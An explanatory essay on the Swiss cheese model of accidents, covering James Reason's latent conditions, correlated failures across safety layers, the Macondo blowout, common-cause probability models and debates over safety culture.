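# Shared organizational weaknesses across safety layers in the Swiss cheese model

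## The Swiss cheese model and where its holes come from

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen in organizations that use several safeguards against a hazard, such as hospitals, airlines and nuclear power stations. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and the holes in a slice are the conditions in which that safeguard would fail. A hazard that gets through one slice is usually stopped by the next, but people come to harm when the holes in every slice line up. The British psychologist James Reason developed the model between the late 1980s and 2000, and it spread widely. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) quotes a safety expert who told a US government committee that six speakers in a row had shown a diagram of the model at a conference.

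In the Swiss cheese model, a layer is any measure meant to stop a hazard from causing harm, and engineers call stacking layers defence in depth. In *Human error*, an article in the British Medical Journal, Reason (2000) counted alarms, physical barriers and automatic shutdowns as layers, along with surgeons, pilots, procedures and administrative controls. He added that the holes in these layers, unlike the holes in real cheese, keep opening, closing and moving.

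A hospital might give patients a strong painkiller through infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a vein at a steady rate. The hazard is an overdose. A nurse enters the rate carefully, a colleague checks the display against the prescription, the pump sounds an alarm if the rate exceeds a set limit, and a bedside monitor warns staff if the patient's breathing slows. All four layers would have to fail before an overdose killed anyone.

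In Reason's model, holes come from active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an error or rule violation by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a nurse entering an infusion rate ten times too high. The hole it opens is usually brief. Latent conditions are lasting weaknesses that designers, managers, builders and procedure writers create, and they may go unnoticed for years. *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, an entry in the patient-safety glossary of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, illustrates the difference with an infusion pump. A mistake in programming the pump is the active failure, and the hospital's use of several types of pump, which makes such mistakes more likely, is the latent condition.

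According to Reason, latent conditions do damage in two ways. They provoke errors in the workplace, through time pressure, fatigue, understaffing or poor equipment. They also leave long-lasting holes in the layers, such as unreliable alarms and unworkable procedures. Having two models of pump on the ward could do both. Suppose the old and new models have different keypads, and a nurse who is used to the new one mistypes the rate on the old one. The colleague who checks the rate also trained on the new model and misreads the display. The pharmacy loaded its dose limits only into the new model, so the old pump gives no alarm. Three of the four layers now have a hole, and all three holes result from how the hospital buys and introduces its pumps.

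Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even as people swat them one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. He looked to latent conditions because mishaps recur, with the same circumstances provoking similar errors in different people. In medicine, for example, staff have repeatedly injected vincristine, a chemotherapy drug meant for a vein, around the spinal cord, which almost always kills the patient. *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors* (Noble and Donaldson, 2010) notes that doctors have known of this mistake since the 1960s and that vigorous efforts had still not eliminated it. This persistence is hard to attribute to a few careless individuals, though it does not prove that a latent condition is at work.

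### From resident pathogens to cheese

Reason's work on accidents grew out of his interest in everyday slips. One afternoon in the early 1970s, he was making tea while a hungry cat howled, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. Larouzee and Le Coze tell this story in *Good and bad reasons* (2020), a history of the model that draws on interviews with Reason. They report that he did not see the slip as random, because he had been doing two similar jobs at the same time. He began to record his own errors, and soon had his wife and students recording theirs.

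The disasters of the 1980s shifted Reason's attention from errors in the kitchen to failures in organizations. Public inquiries into the loss of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge and the fire at King's Cross station in London concluded that front-line staff had inherited defects from poor design, conflicting goals and bad management decisions. Reason, who had spent two years as a medical student, compared these defects, which he then called latent failures, to "resident pathogens" in the body. Like the factors behind cancer or heart disease, they remain in place until they combine with others, and no single one is enough to cause the illness. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) concluded from this comparison that accidents are more likely in systems with more pathogens, and that people higher in an organization have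 more opportunity to create them.

He acknowledged that the metaphor was far from a workable theory. If investigators could identify latent failures only by working backwards from an accident, the idea would be largely discredited, as happened to "accident proneness", the belief that certain individuals attract accidents.

The drawing started with John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer whom Reason had met at a conference on human error in 1981. In a pub one evening in 1987, Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added the holes. Wreathall contributed the idea of defence in depth, since nuclear engineers already thought in terms of successive barriers. The version Reason published in 1990 had five planes: senior decision makers, line management, preconditions (sound equipment and a skilled, alert workforce), productive activities, and defences. Only the last represented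 safeguards. Reason assumed that most of the trouble began with management, at the other end of the stack.

He also described how one poor decision by senior executives can cause different problems across departments, including too few staff and bad schedules in operations, poorly trained workers, shoddy maintenance and the purchase of dangerous equipment. Each of these problems can have several effects, and the same effect can have several causes. Bad training can produce time pressure, ignorance of the system or low motivation, but time pressure can also come from scheduling or maintenance. In the hospital, a single budget cut might leave a tired nurse, a colleague who never learned to use the old pump, and an alarm that nobody has serviced, and an investigator on the ward would see little connection between the three faults.

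Reason thought executives making such decisions would tend to err in favour of production when it competes with safety for the same resources. Money spent on production has fairly certain results, and the feedback is quick and, when the news is good, pleasant. The results of spending on safety are uncertain in the short term, and the feedback may become compelling only after a major accident. This bias puts pressure on every safeguard, though Reason did not claim that it weakens them all equally.

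Reason drew his evidence from the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% of them to human performance and 33% to deficient design. Deficient procedures or documentation were the largest group of human performance causes, at 43%, while failure to follow procedures made up 16%. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of all the root causes, and that most of the others began in maintenance or in management decisions. This is fairly good support for the claim that holes come mostly from upstream, at least in one industry over two years. It doesn't show whether one upstream decision opened several holes at the same plant, because each cause was counted separately.

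Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, proposed the Swiss cheese name in the early 1990s, based on the round holes in one of the 1990 drawings. According to *Meeting Professor James Reason CBE* (Wickham, 2012), a safety professional's notes of Reason's remarks, Reason never called the model that himself but said he loved the name. He kept redrawing the model. A 1993 version added an arrow from management decisions directly to the defences, because his study of accident reports, including the one on the space shuttle Challenger, had persuaded him that a catastrophe could happen without any active failure.

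### The two figures of 1997

Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) contains two versions of the model. Hopkins (2023) reprints both in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, an essay defending Reason, and calls them the elaborated and streamlined versions.

The elaborated figure appears on page 17 and on the front cover. Across the top, a hazard passes through four failing layers and ends in losses. A triangle below has organizational factors at its base, local workplace conditions in the middle and unsafe acts at the tip. SAFTENG's *The model of an Organizational Accident (Reason, 1997)*, a trade summary, lists decisions about planning, designing, communicating, budgeting and auditing among the organizational factors. It also names safety culture, the shared values and practices that shape how an organization treats hazards, as a strong influence.

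Two routes lead from that base up to the layers. In the first, an organizational decision creates bad working conditions, which provoke an unsafe act that opens a hole. The second bypasses front-line staff. Hopkins gives the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents as examples, because the crews did nothing unsafe and both accidents resulted from decisions that managers made before launch. The hospital's purchasing decision would open a hole by each route. The mixed pump models confuse the nurse, who mistypes the rate, and they also leave the old pump without its dose limits, through no action of the ward staff.

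The streamlined figure, on page 12, has no triangle. It shows a row of slices, with labels that attribute some holes to active failures and others to latent conditions. This is enough to illustrate how a hazard gets through. But the mistyped rate and the silent alarm would appear as two unconnected holes in two slices, so a reader who knows only this version couldn't tell whether they had one origin or were separate pieces of bad luck. Hopkins suggests that this version is the better known probably because it looks more like cheese, but he finds it the less helpful of the two because it doesn't show where the holes come from.

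In 2000, Reason simplified the model again for medical readers, who knew less about human factors than people in aviation or nuclear power. The text of his article distinguishes active failures from latent conditions and traces latent conditions to top-level management. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that the diagram does not make this distinction. It also does not trace latent conditions to management, because it shows hazards, losses and slices but leaves out the managers who formed the first plane in the 1990 version.

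Some of how people now understand the model may come from that diagram. Perneger describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm following when all of them align by chance. Reason's article describes the holes as shifting and momentarily lining up, but it does not attribute the alignment to chance. Perneger also showed the 2000 diagram, without its labels, to health professionals who used the model regularly. Most recognized the slices as barriers and the holes as failures, but few understood that a hole could stand for a latent condition as well as an unsafe act. Hiding the labels made the test hard, so the result is better evidence about the drawing than about what these people knew of Reason's theory.

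### From latent error to latent condition

Reason changed his terms as often as his drawings, from latent errors in 1988 to latent failures in 1990, back to latent errors in 1993, and to latent conditions from 1997. He made the last change on the advice of Wreathall, who explained in a 2014 interview with Larouzee that a decision can create a dangerous condition without being an error. Reason came to regret the older terms. In Wickham's notes, he compares latent conditions to the oxygen in a fire, which is a condition of the fire but which nobody would call a failure.

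This changed the theory as well as the wording. In 1990 Reason had traced latent failures mainly to the errors of high-level decision makers. By 2000 he was writing that their decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be." His 1990 paper already contained the grounds for this correction, because it described much of an executive's job as allocating limited money, equipment, people and time. Suppose the hospital can afford new pumps for only half its wards this year. Some wards will go without however it divides the money, and few people would fault it for choosing intensive care, where the patients are sickest. But the general wards then keep the old model, nurses who move between wards have to work with both, and the pharmacy must maintain two sets of dose limits with only enough staff for one.

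An inquiry that looks for a blunder by this hospital's top managers will not find one, and may conclude that the nurse was careless or that the accident was bad luck. Better managers might have noticed the problem, but they would not have removed it either. Reason regarded latent conditions as inevitable in any system, but he thought people could find and fix them before an accident. That is seldom possible with active failures, because their particular forms are hard to foresee. The older usage survives in AHRQ's entry, which has both names in its title and still defines a latent condition as a failure of organization or design.

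Even a well-run organization has latent conditions, and the people whose decisions create them are often responsible for more than one layer. The hospital bought the pumps, wrote the checking procedure, trained both nurses and set the alarm limits. A company that trains, tests and monitors its own AI models is in a similar position. This raises the question of whether the holes in layers made by one organization are independent. Hopkins observes that if layers are independent and each seldom fails, they are extremely unlikely to all fail together. He also holds that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, and that the reasons trace back to organizational causes, possibly only a few. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) made the related argument that culture could reach every layer. Critics have since disagreed about whether his model wrongly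 treats the layers as independent.

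## What correlated holes are and how they change the probability of an accident

Two layers are independent if learning that one has failed gives no information about whether the other has. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure probabilities. If a nurse's check and a pump's alarm each miss one overdose in 100, and the two are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. A third such layer lowers this to one in a million. Much of the appeal of defence in depth comes from this arithmetic.

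Correlated holes occur together more often than multiplying their individual probabilities would predict, so an investigator who finds one has reason to expect another in the next layer.

### Four ways for layers to fail together

Layers sometimes fail together by coincidence. For example, a visitor distracts the nurse while she types the rate, and the alarm's speaker happens to have broken that morning. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities already accounts for these coincidences, which are rare if the layers are good.

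Layers can also have a shared source, which is a condition that would change the failure probability of two or more layers if only that condition changed. The hospital's mixture of pump models is an example.

In a cascade, the failure of one layer disables another. Suppose the nurse selects the wrong drug on the pump's menu. The pump then loads the dose limits for that drug, and its alarm does not sound at a rate that is dangerous for the drug actually in the syringe.

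Reliance weakens a layer when people expect another layer to catch mistakes. The colleague who should compare the display with the prescription only glances at it, because she trusts the alarm to catch any serious mistake. Nothing has broken, but her check is weaker than the hospital's managers believe.

A condition is a shared source if changing it alone would change both layers. If the hospital bought a single model of pump, typing errors would become rarer and every pump would have its dose limits, so the mixture of models is a shared source. The visitor is not, because keeping him off the ward would not have repaired the speaker. Changing a condition alone means holding the performance of the other layers fixed. Otherwise every cascade would pass this test, because anything that led the nurse to pick the wrong drug would seem to have weakened the alarm as well.

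### The Macondo blowout

Hopkins concedes that layers are often not fully independent and that the failure of one sometimes causes the rest to fail. His example is the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which he analyses at length in *Decisões desastrosas* (Hopkins, 2022), the Portuguese edition of a book he published in 2012. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. BP owned the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had cemented the bottom of the well. Four layers should have prevented the blowout: the cement, a pressure test to confirm that the cement had sealed the well, monitoring of the fluid flowing in and out, and the blowout preventer, a device on the sea floor that could cut the drill pipe and close the well.

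People relied on both earlier and later defences in this sequence. The engineers took risks with the cement because they expected the pressure test to reveal any problem. Early on the day of the blowout, they declared the cement job a success because as much fluid had come out of the well as had gone in. Størseth, Hauge and Tinmannsvik (2014), in *Safety barriers*, a re-analysis of Hopkins's account, point out that this was evidence about only one of at least four ways the cement could have failed. BP nevertheless sent home the contractors who were waiting to evaluate the cement.

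That evening the crew ran the pressure test. They released the pressure in the drill pipe to zero. It should have stayed there if the cement was holding, but it rose both times they tried. They believed the cement was sound, so they accepted a theory that heavy fluid above a rubber seal was causing the reading. They then checked a second pipe, where the pressure stayed at zero, and passed the well.

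After two declarations of success, the drillers saw little need to watch the flow closely. They emptied other tanks into the one that received fluid from the well, which hid any increase, and later sent the returning fluid straight into the sea. According to *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout* (Hopkins, 2011), a working paper for US accident investigators, the well flowed for 48 minutes before mud and gas reached the deck, and for 20 of those minutes the contractor responsible for monitoring could not measure what was coming out.

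The last step was a cascade, in which the crew's delay caused the blowout preventer to fail. Its designers had assumed that an alert crew would activate it soon after a well began to flow. By the time the Macondo crew did so, the blowout had bent the drill pipe inside the device, and its shears could not cut through. Hopkins argues that in an emergency the preventer therefore added little protection beyond what careful monitoring already gave. The preventer was a weak layer in any case, because its shears could not cut the joints between sections of pipe, which made up about a tenth of the pipe's length. A 2009 study for Transocean found 11 cases in which deepwater crews had lost control of a well and activated a preventer, and the device worked in only six.

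Pressure to save time and money is the obvious candidate for a shared source. The well was 38 days late and about $58 million over budget. BP's drilling group had a target of cutting costs by 7%, and bonuses at both BP and Transocean depended heavily on costs. To apply the test, we imagine removing this pressure while leaving everything else as it was, including the crew's faith in the cement. Monitoring would probably have improved. The crew were doing several jobs at once because tank cleaners were due at midnight, and with more time they could have done them one after another and kept the instruments working. It is less clear whether BP would have evaluated the cement, because its engineers thought they already knew the answer. The chief counsel of the presidential commission on the spill also doubted that the rig's schedule was a direct factor, though he accepted that the crew were under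 time pressure. The pressure to save time is therefore a plausible but disputed shared source for two layers, and it does not explain the design of the shears.

The belief that one tested barrier was enough is a more convincing example of a shared weakness. Hopkins found no real commitment to defence in depth on the rig. A crew that thought every layer mattered would have taken the odd pressure readings more seriously and kept watching the flow whatever the test result. If Hopkins is right, the reliance on other barriers at each step came from this same belief. Transocean already had reason to correct it. In December 2009, one of its North Sea crews accepted a well after a pressure test, apparently stopped monitoring it, and was surprised when mud overflowed onto the rig. The company warned its North Sea fleet against complacency six days before the Macondo blowout, but the warning apparently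 never reached the Deepwater Horizon.

Størseth and colleagues conclude that the layers at Macondo were not independent at all. In their view, one team made an operational decision to declare the cement job a success, and everyone downstream then acted on the premise that it was. They also note that many of the people who approved changes to the well's design had worked on the plan, so the review had the same blind spots as the design. An interim report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also found that the failures "were not isolated events". A single accident can show how layers come to depend on each other, but not how often this happens.

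### Averaging over the organization's states

A shared source raises the probability of joint failure even without cascade or reliance. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, illustrate why with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. Somebody picks one of the conditions at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so multiplication gives a 25% chance of two tails. The true chance is 26%, the average of 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6, because both coins respond to the same condition even though neither affects the other.

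For safety layers, the condition is the state of the organization, such as whether it is well staffed or in the middle of a budget cut. Let a(s) and b(s) be the probabilities that layers A and B fail when the organization is in state s, and suppose that the layers are independent once the state is fixed. In any one state, both fail with probability a(s) × b(s). Weighting each state by how often it occurs gives the overall probability:

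P(both fail) = average of [a(s) × b(s)]

Someone who multiplies the two layers' overall failure rates calculates something else:

(average of a(s)) × (average of b(s))

The difference between these two quantities is, by definition, the covariance of a and b. Therefore:

P(both fail) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when the states that weaken one layer tend to weaken the other, and zero when either layer is equally reliable in every state. If both layers respond to the organization's state in the same way, the covariance equals the variance of their failure probability, which cannot be negative. For three or more layers, the probability that all of them fail is still the average, across states, of the product of their failure probabilities, but a single covariance no longer explains the whole difference between that average and the product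 of the layers' average failure probabilities.

Eckhardt and Lee of NASA proved this result for software in which separate teams write the same program and the finished versions vote on the answer. The versions correspond to layers and the inputs to states. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and even teams that never communicate will tend to go wrong on the hard ones. The versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in practice. High reliability does not remove the problem, because the departure from independence depends on how much the difficulty varies. In one of their illustrations, each version failed on two inputs in 10,000 and the target was fewer than one system failure in a billion. Five versions would have been enough if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model the system needed 17.

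An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson supported the prediction. They had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), the results overwhelmingly ruled out the possibility that the versions failed independently. Correlation reduced the benefit of the extra versions, but groups of three, deciding by majority, were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions.

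The algebra stays the same when organizational states replace inputs, and Littlewood and colleagues cite work that applies the approach to systems without software. Using it for a real organization also assumes that the layers fail independently once the organization's state is fixed. This assumption fails for Macondo, where poor monitoring disabled the blowout preventer. When one layer's failure can also disable another, the covariance usually understates the danger.

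An invented example gives a sense of scale. An organization is in a good state 90% of the time, when each of its layers fails on 0.2% of the occasions that test it. The other 10% of the time it is in a poor state, and each layer fails on 8.2% of occasions. Anyone who looks at a layer's overall record sees a respectable figure:

0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.082 = 0.01, or 1%

If three such layers were independent, all of them would fail together once in a million occasions. The average of the product is much larger:

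0.9 × 0.002³ + 0.1 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.000055, or 5.5 in 100,000

This is 55 times the figure for independent layers, and almost every one of these triple failures happens in the poor state. Making the layers perfect in the good state would therefore prevent hardly any accidents, while halving the time spent in the poor state would halve their number. The dependence would also be easy to overlook, because the correlation coefficient between the failures of any two layers is only about 0.06, on a scale where 1 means they always fail together.

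Adding a fourth layer of the same kind cuts the probability of an accident about 12-fold, to 4.5 in a million. An independent layer that fails 1% of the time, such as one run by another body whose reliability did not vary with this organization's state, would cut it 100-fold. The layer of the same kind helps less because an organization in which three layers have just failed is almost certainly in its poor state, where the fourth fails 8.2% of the time.

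Even one failure is informative. Of all the failures of a single layer, 82% occur in the poor state, so the chance that the next layer also fails is:

0.82 × 0.082 + 0.18 × 0.002 ≈ 0.068, or 6.8%

The probability was 1% before the first failure. A hospital that only replaces a dead alarm ignores the evidence that its other safety layers are more likely to be faulty too.

The same calculation applies to an outsider who doesn't know whether an organization is good or poor, if nine in ten such organizations are good and one in ten is poor. Someone who knew that this one was poor could multiply the layers' failure probabilities again, using 8.2% for each layer.

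### Layers that make up for each other

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's result to software versions written using deliberately different methods. A problem that is hard under one method may be easy under another, so the covariance can be smaller than with a single method, or even negative. Layers with negatively correlated failures fail together less often than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

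Two checks in one organization can fail together less often than independent checks would if one team compensates for the other. Suppose a hospital ward is short of nurses in half the weeks of the year, and its pharmacists check doses with special care in those weeks. The nurses' check then fails 1.8% of the time and the pharmacists' check 0.2%. In the other weeks the two figures are reversed. Each check still fails 1% of the time on average, but both fail together on 36 occasions in a million, instead of the 100 expected if their failures were independent.

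Hopkins cites a study by Jan Hayes of managers at hazardous plants who were strongly committed to defence in depth. When these managers found that a layer was missing, they either limited production or arranged a temporary substitute, such as extra monitoring. People can compensate only for failures they know about. The crew at Macondo took no extra care when the cement failed, because they thought it had succeeded.

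Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation for a real system. Littlewood and Miller had calculated correlations from two sets of experimental programs, and the one negative result came from a rather contrived comparison. A second development method may also be so much less reliable than the first that a pair with one version from each does worse than two versions built by the first. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version more reliable while making the versions less diverse.

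### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate dependence between backup components. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple failures "from shared root causes". It adds that, in practice, analysts use the category for potentially important dependencies whose mechanisms their plant model does not represent explicitly. If the model already includes a power supply that feeds two pumps, for example, analysts don't need a separate allowance for the loss of that supply.

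The simplest way to make the allowance is the beta-factor model. It attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to causes that disable all the components at once, and treats the remaining failures as independent. If each of n layers fails with probability p, then:

P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Adding layers soon makes the second term negligible but does not change the first term, βp, so the probability of joint failure cannot go below βp. With p at 1% and β at 5%, that minimum is 500 joint failures per million occasions. The table compares this with independent layers and with the two-state example.

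| Number of layers | Joint failures per million, independent layers | Two-state example | Beta factor of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 676 | 590 |
| 3 | 1 | 55 | 501 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 500 |

The two models of dependence nearly agree for two layers but diverge as more are added, because they assume different things about the shared source. The beta-factor model amounts to a version of the averaging formula in which one rare state makes every layer fail with certainty. In the two-state example, each layer still works about 92% of the time in the poor state, so every additional layer further reduces the probability of an accident. A power cut that silences all of a hospital's alarms resembles the beta-factor case, while a training budget that leaves each check slightly worse is closer to the two-state one. An organization may well have both kinds of shared source, in which case adding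 layers can't reduce the probability of an accident below the probability of the states in which none of them works.

Eckhardt and Lee found a similar lower limit on the probability of failure when several versions of a program vote on the output. If more than half of all programmers would get a certain input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. In one of their examples, the failure probability could not drop below five in a million, however many versions were used.

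### Estimating the organization's effect

A beta factor does not identify what the layers share, so it cannot predict how much a change in management would help. Organizational risk models are designed to do both. *The work process analysis model (WPAM)* (Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis, 1994) presents one for nuclear plants. Conventional risk assessments list a plant's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would cause an accident. WPAM focuses on work processes, the standard sequences of tasks by which a plant does jobs such as maintenance. If staff maintain two pumps through the same process, a weakness in how they plan or check the work can disable both. The model therefore recalculates the probability of each cut set to reflect the organizational factors behind its failures.

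Murphy and Paté-Cornell's SAM framework, from 1996, has three levels, and its name stands for system, action and management. The analyst begins with a technical model of how the system fails, then identifies the decisions and actions of staff that alter those probabilities. The final step is to estimate how management, through incentives, training or resources, makes each action more or less likely. The probability of an accident under a given style of management is then an average over the possible actions:

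P(accident | management) = sum over actions of P(accident | action) × P(action | management)

One management factor can influence several actions, and each action can weaken a different layer, so the calculation includes that factor as a shared source of weakness.

Both models need numbers that hardly anyone has measured. Littlewood and colleagues describe an equivalent problem in software, where a researcher would need many independently written versions of the same program to estimate how difficult an input is. For organizations, a researcher would need records of which layers failed together in many similar companies, or in one company in many different states. Major accidents are too rare to provide these records, and companies do not record whether they were in a good or poor state each week. Analysts therefore ask experts to rate an organization and to judge how strongly its weaknesses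 affect each layer. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* includes human and organizational errors among the common causes of failure and lists the "careful encoding of expert opinions" among the ways to obtain probabilities.

The results can be very sensitive to these judgements. Suppose two experts agree that each of three layers fails 1% of the time overall, and that the organization is in a poor state 10% of the time. One believes that each layer fails 8.2% of the time in the poor state and 0.2% in the good state. The other believes the figures are 5.5% and 0.5%. The first will predict 55 triple failures per million occasions and the second 17. Because they agree on the overall failure rates, data on those rates cannot settle the disagreement. Records of how often two particular layers fail together could settle it, since the first expert expects this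 676 times per million occasions and the second 325, but the organization would need many thousands of recorded occasions to tell which is right.

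## Reason's argument that culture reaches every layer

In organizational risk models, many kinds of weakness can affect several safety layers at once. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason argued that only safety culture could affect every layer.

He began by separating individual accidents from organizational ones. When a builder falls off a ladder, the person who slips also suffers the injury, and there was little between him and the hazard. Organizational accidents, such as the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in 1986, happen in systems with many layers and can devastate people who had nothing to do with the work. Reason's argument about these systems has four steps:

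1. Their layers are of many kinds and belong to many different parts of the organization.
2. Only something equally widespread can weaken all of them together.
3. Culture is the most likely candidate, because its influence extends to every part of an organization.
4. Well-defended systems are therefore especially vulnerable to a poor culture. A single error or broken part rarely defeats them, but culture can act on every layer.

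Reason also thought that people behind strong defences lose their fear more easily. A miner can see the danger and will usually take care even with poor equipment. Nuclear plant operators work at a distance from the hazard and may never see an accident. One manager at Chernobyl told the principal investigator that a nuclear plant was only a big samovar, a Russian tea urn.

### Three routes from culture to holes

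According to Reason, a poor culture leads to more errors and violations by front-line staff. Managers who care little about working conditions tolerate bad training and confusing procedures, which cause mistakes. He thought the effect on violations might be even stronger, because people break safety rules more readily when they believe the organization puts production first.

A poor culture also creates lasting weaknesses through careless maintenance, inadequate equipment or neglect of emergency training. Reason describes an extreme case in the Victorian Royal Navy. Between the 1860s and the 1880s, captains won promotion by having gleaming ships, so their crews took watertight doors off the hinges and polished them until they no longer kept out water.

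Finally, people in a poor culture leave known weaknesses uncorrected. Reason considered this the most insidious and far-reaching effect. Nobody can understand all of a complex system, so even an organization with an excellent culture will have unnoticed holes. In his view, the crucial difference between cultures is what people do about known holes.

Reason's example was Barings, a London bank that collapsed in 1995. Shortly before, managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the dealings of the Singapore office. The group treasurer later admitted that reconciling the accounts should have come first, "but there was always something else more pressing". Reason took this to mean that the managers had not been alarmed enough to act.

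Slow repairs can greatly increase how often all the layers are out of action at once. Suppose that each of three layers develops a fault once every 100 weeks, independently of the others, and that staff take a week to repair it. Each layer is then out of action 1% of the time, and all three are out together one millionth of the time. If repairs take five weeks instead, each layer is out 5% of the time, and all three are out together 125 millionths of the time. The hazard has a clear path 125 times as often, even though faults are no more frequent. Making faults five times as frequent would have the same effect, but repair times can increase more than fault rates, because a fault that staff could fix in a week may remain for years if nobody treats it as urgent.

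### Other things that reach several layers

The claim that only culture can affect every layer is too strong. The hospital's budget cut and a badly run maintenance team can each weaken several layers, and both pass the test for a shared source.

Reason could reply that these are part of culture, since later in the same paper he lists time pressure and cost-cutting among the "cultural drivers" of accidents. But if culture includes the budget, his claim means little more than that something about an organization as a whole can weaken all its layers. Counting the budget as culture also fits poorly with the definition he quotes, in which shared values and beliefs interact with an organization's structures and control systems. If two hospitals had staff with identical values, the one that lost a fifth of its maintenance money would still have worse pumps and alarms.

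The second step of the argument has a different problem, which is that a shared source can cause an accident without extending throughout the organization. It only has to reach the layers that guard against one hazard, and these may be close together. The nurse, the colleague who checks her and the bedside monitor are all on one ward. Reason's premise is more convincing for a large plant, where engineers, operators and emergency planners work in separate departments and each look after a different layer.

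Culture is more plausibly one of several shared sources of weakness, with unusually wide effects. It can also make the others worse. A budget cut may open the holes, but staff attitudes to known faults affect how long they stay open.

### One culture or many

The third step assumes that the same culture extends to every part of an organization. Surveys of hospital staff suggest that much of it is local. Deilkås and Hofoss (2010), in *Patient safety culture lives in departments and wards*, analysed 1,306 questionnaires from clinical staff at a Norwegian university hospital. They found that 86% of the variation in safety climate, their term for one group of attitudes to safety, was between individuals, 9% was between wards and 5% was between departments. Scores correlated at about 0.14 between two colleagues on the same ward, and at about 0.05 between two people on different wards of the same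 department. The nurse and the colleague who checks her pump therefore probably share more attitudes with each other than with someone in another department.

This suggests that culture connects neighbouring layers more tightly than distant ones. However, a survey of one hospital can't detect what everyone there has in common. If all staff thought it pointless to report faults, scores would be low everywhere and the wards would not differ. Deilkås and Hofoss accept that hospitals probably have their own cultures, though they cite American research in which working groups may have differed more than hospitals did. *Patient safety culture in resource-limited healthcare settings* (Fekadu, Muir and colleagues, 2025), a survey of five Ethiopian hospitals, also found differences between units, with intensive care units scoring significantly lower than others.

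There is some evidence on the other side. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a report from Brookhaven National Laboratory, found that at one plant a safety culture scale did not distinguish between groups that ought to have differed. The plant may have had a uniform culture, or the scale may have been too crude to find the differences.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed 2,876 survey replies from 63 US nuclear sites. Their published statistics imply that differences between sites accounted for only about 6% of the variation in individual scores. A common influence this weak can still matter. In the invented two-state organization, a similarly small correlation between layers made triple failures far more common. However, these surveys measure attitudes rather than failure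 rates, so they cannot establish that culture has such an effect.

### Diagnosing culture after an accident

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his 1997 book, Reason compared passengers' risk of being in a fatal accident across the world's airlines. In 1995, the risk ranged from 1 in 11 million on the safest airlines to 1 in 260,000 on the most dangerous, a 42-fold difference. Because airlines fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews, he attributed most of the difference to culture, though he allowed that national and company resources played a part. But he gave no measurement of any airline's culture, and other influences, such as the quality of regulators and airports, could explain some of the difference he attributed to it.

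The Barings example has a similar weakness. The treasurer's remark is good evidence that managers knew of a problem and left it alone, but not of why. A treasurer at a bank with a conscientious culture but too few accountants might have said the same thing.

Two accounts of the Chernobyl accident blame culture but disagree about what the operators did wrong. Reason wrote that the operators disabled one safety system after another because they had "never learned to be afraid". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, says that the operators insisted they had followed procedures and that investigators found no specific deviation. It blames an engineering culture in which people changed parts of the control rods without keeping adequate records. Culture doesn't explain very much about the accident if it can fit either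 account.

Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, found possibly circular explanations in accident reports by Norway's petroleum regulators. Since 2001, Norwegian rules have required oil companies to promote a sound health, safety and environment culture. Investigators inferred that companies had a poor culture because staff had broken many rules, then used the poor culture to explain why staff broke them. Bye and colleagues warn that such an explanation can end the search for causes too early. An investigator who stops at "poor culture" may never ask whether staff could have followed the rules and still done their jobs.

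### Measuring culture in advance

To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure culture before they know about the accidents. If Reason's argument is correct, organizations that score poorly should take longer to correct known faults, and their layers should be defective at the same time more often than they would be if each layer failed independently.

The nuclear survey comes fairly close to testing the prediction about known faults. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's 2010 culture score with its safety record in 2010 and 2011. Sites with better scores had fewer inspection findings that the regulator attributed to poor identification and resolution of problems, with a correlation of −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. For findings about human performance, the correlation was −0.28 in 2010 and an insignificant −0.12 in 2011. One would expect this pattern if culture mattered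 mainly through the correction of known faults, but with only 63 sites, the difference between the two measures could easily be due to chance.

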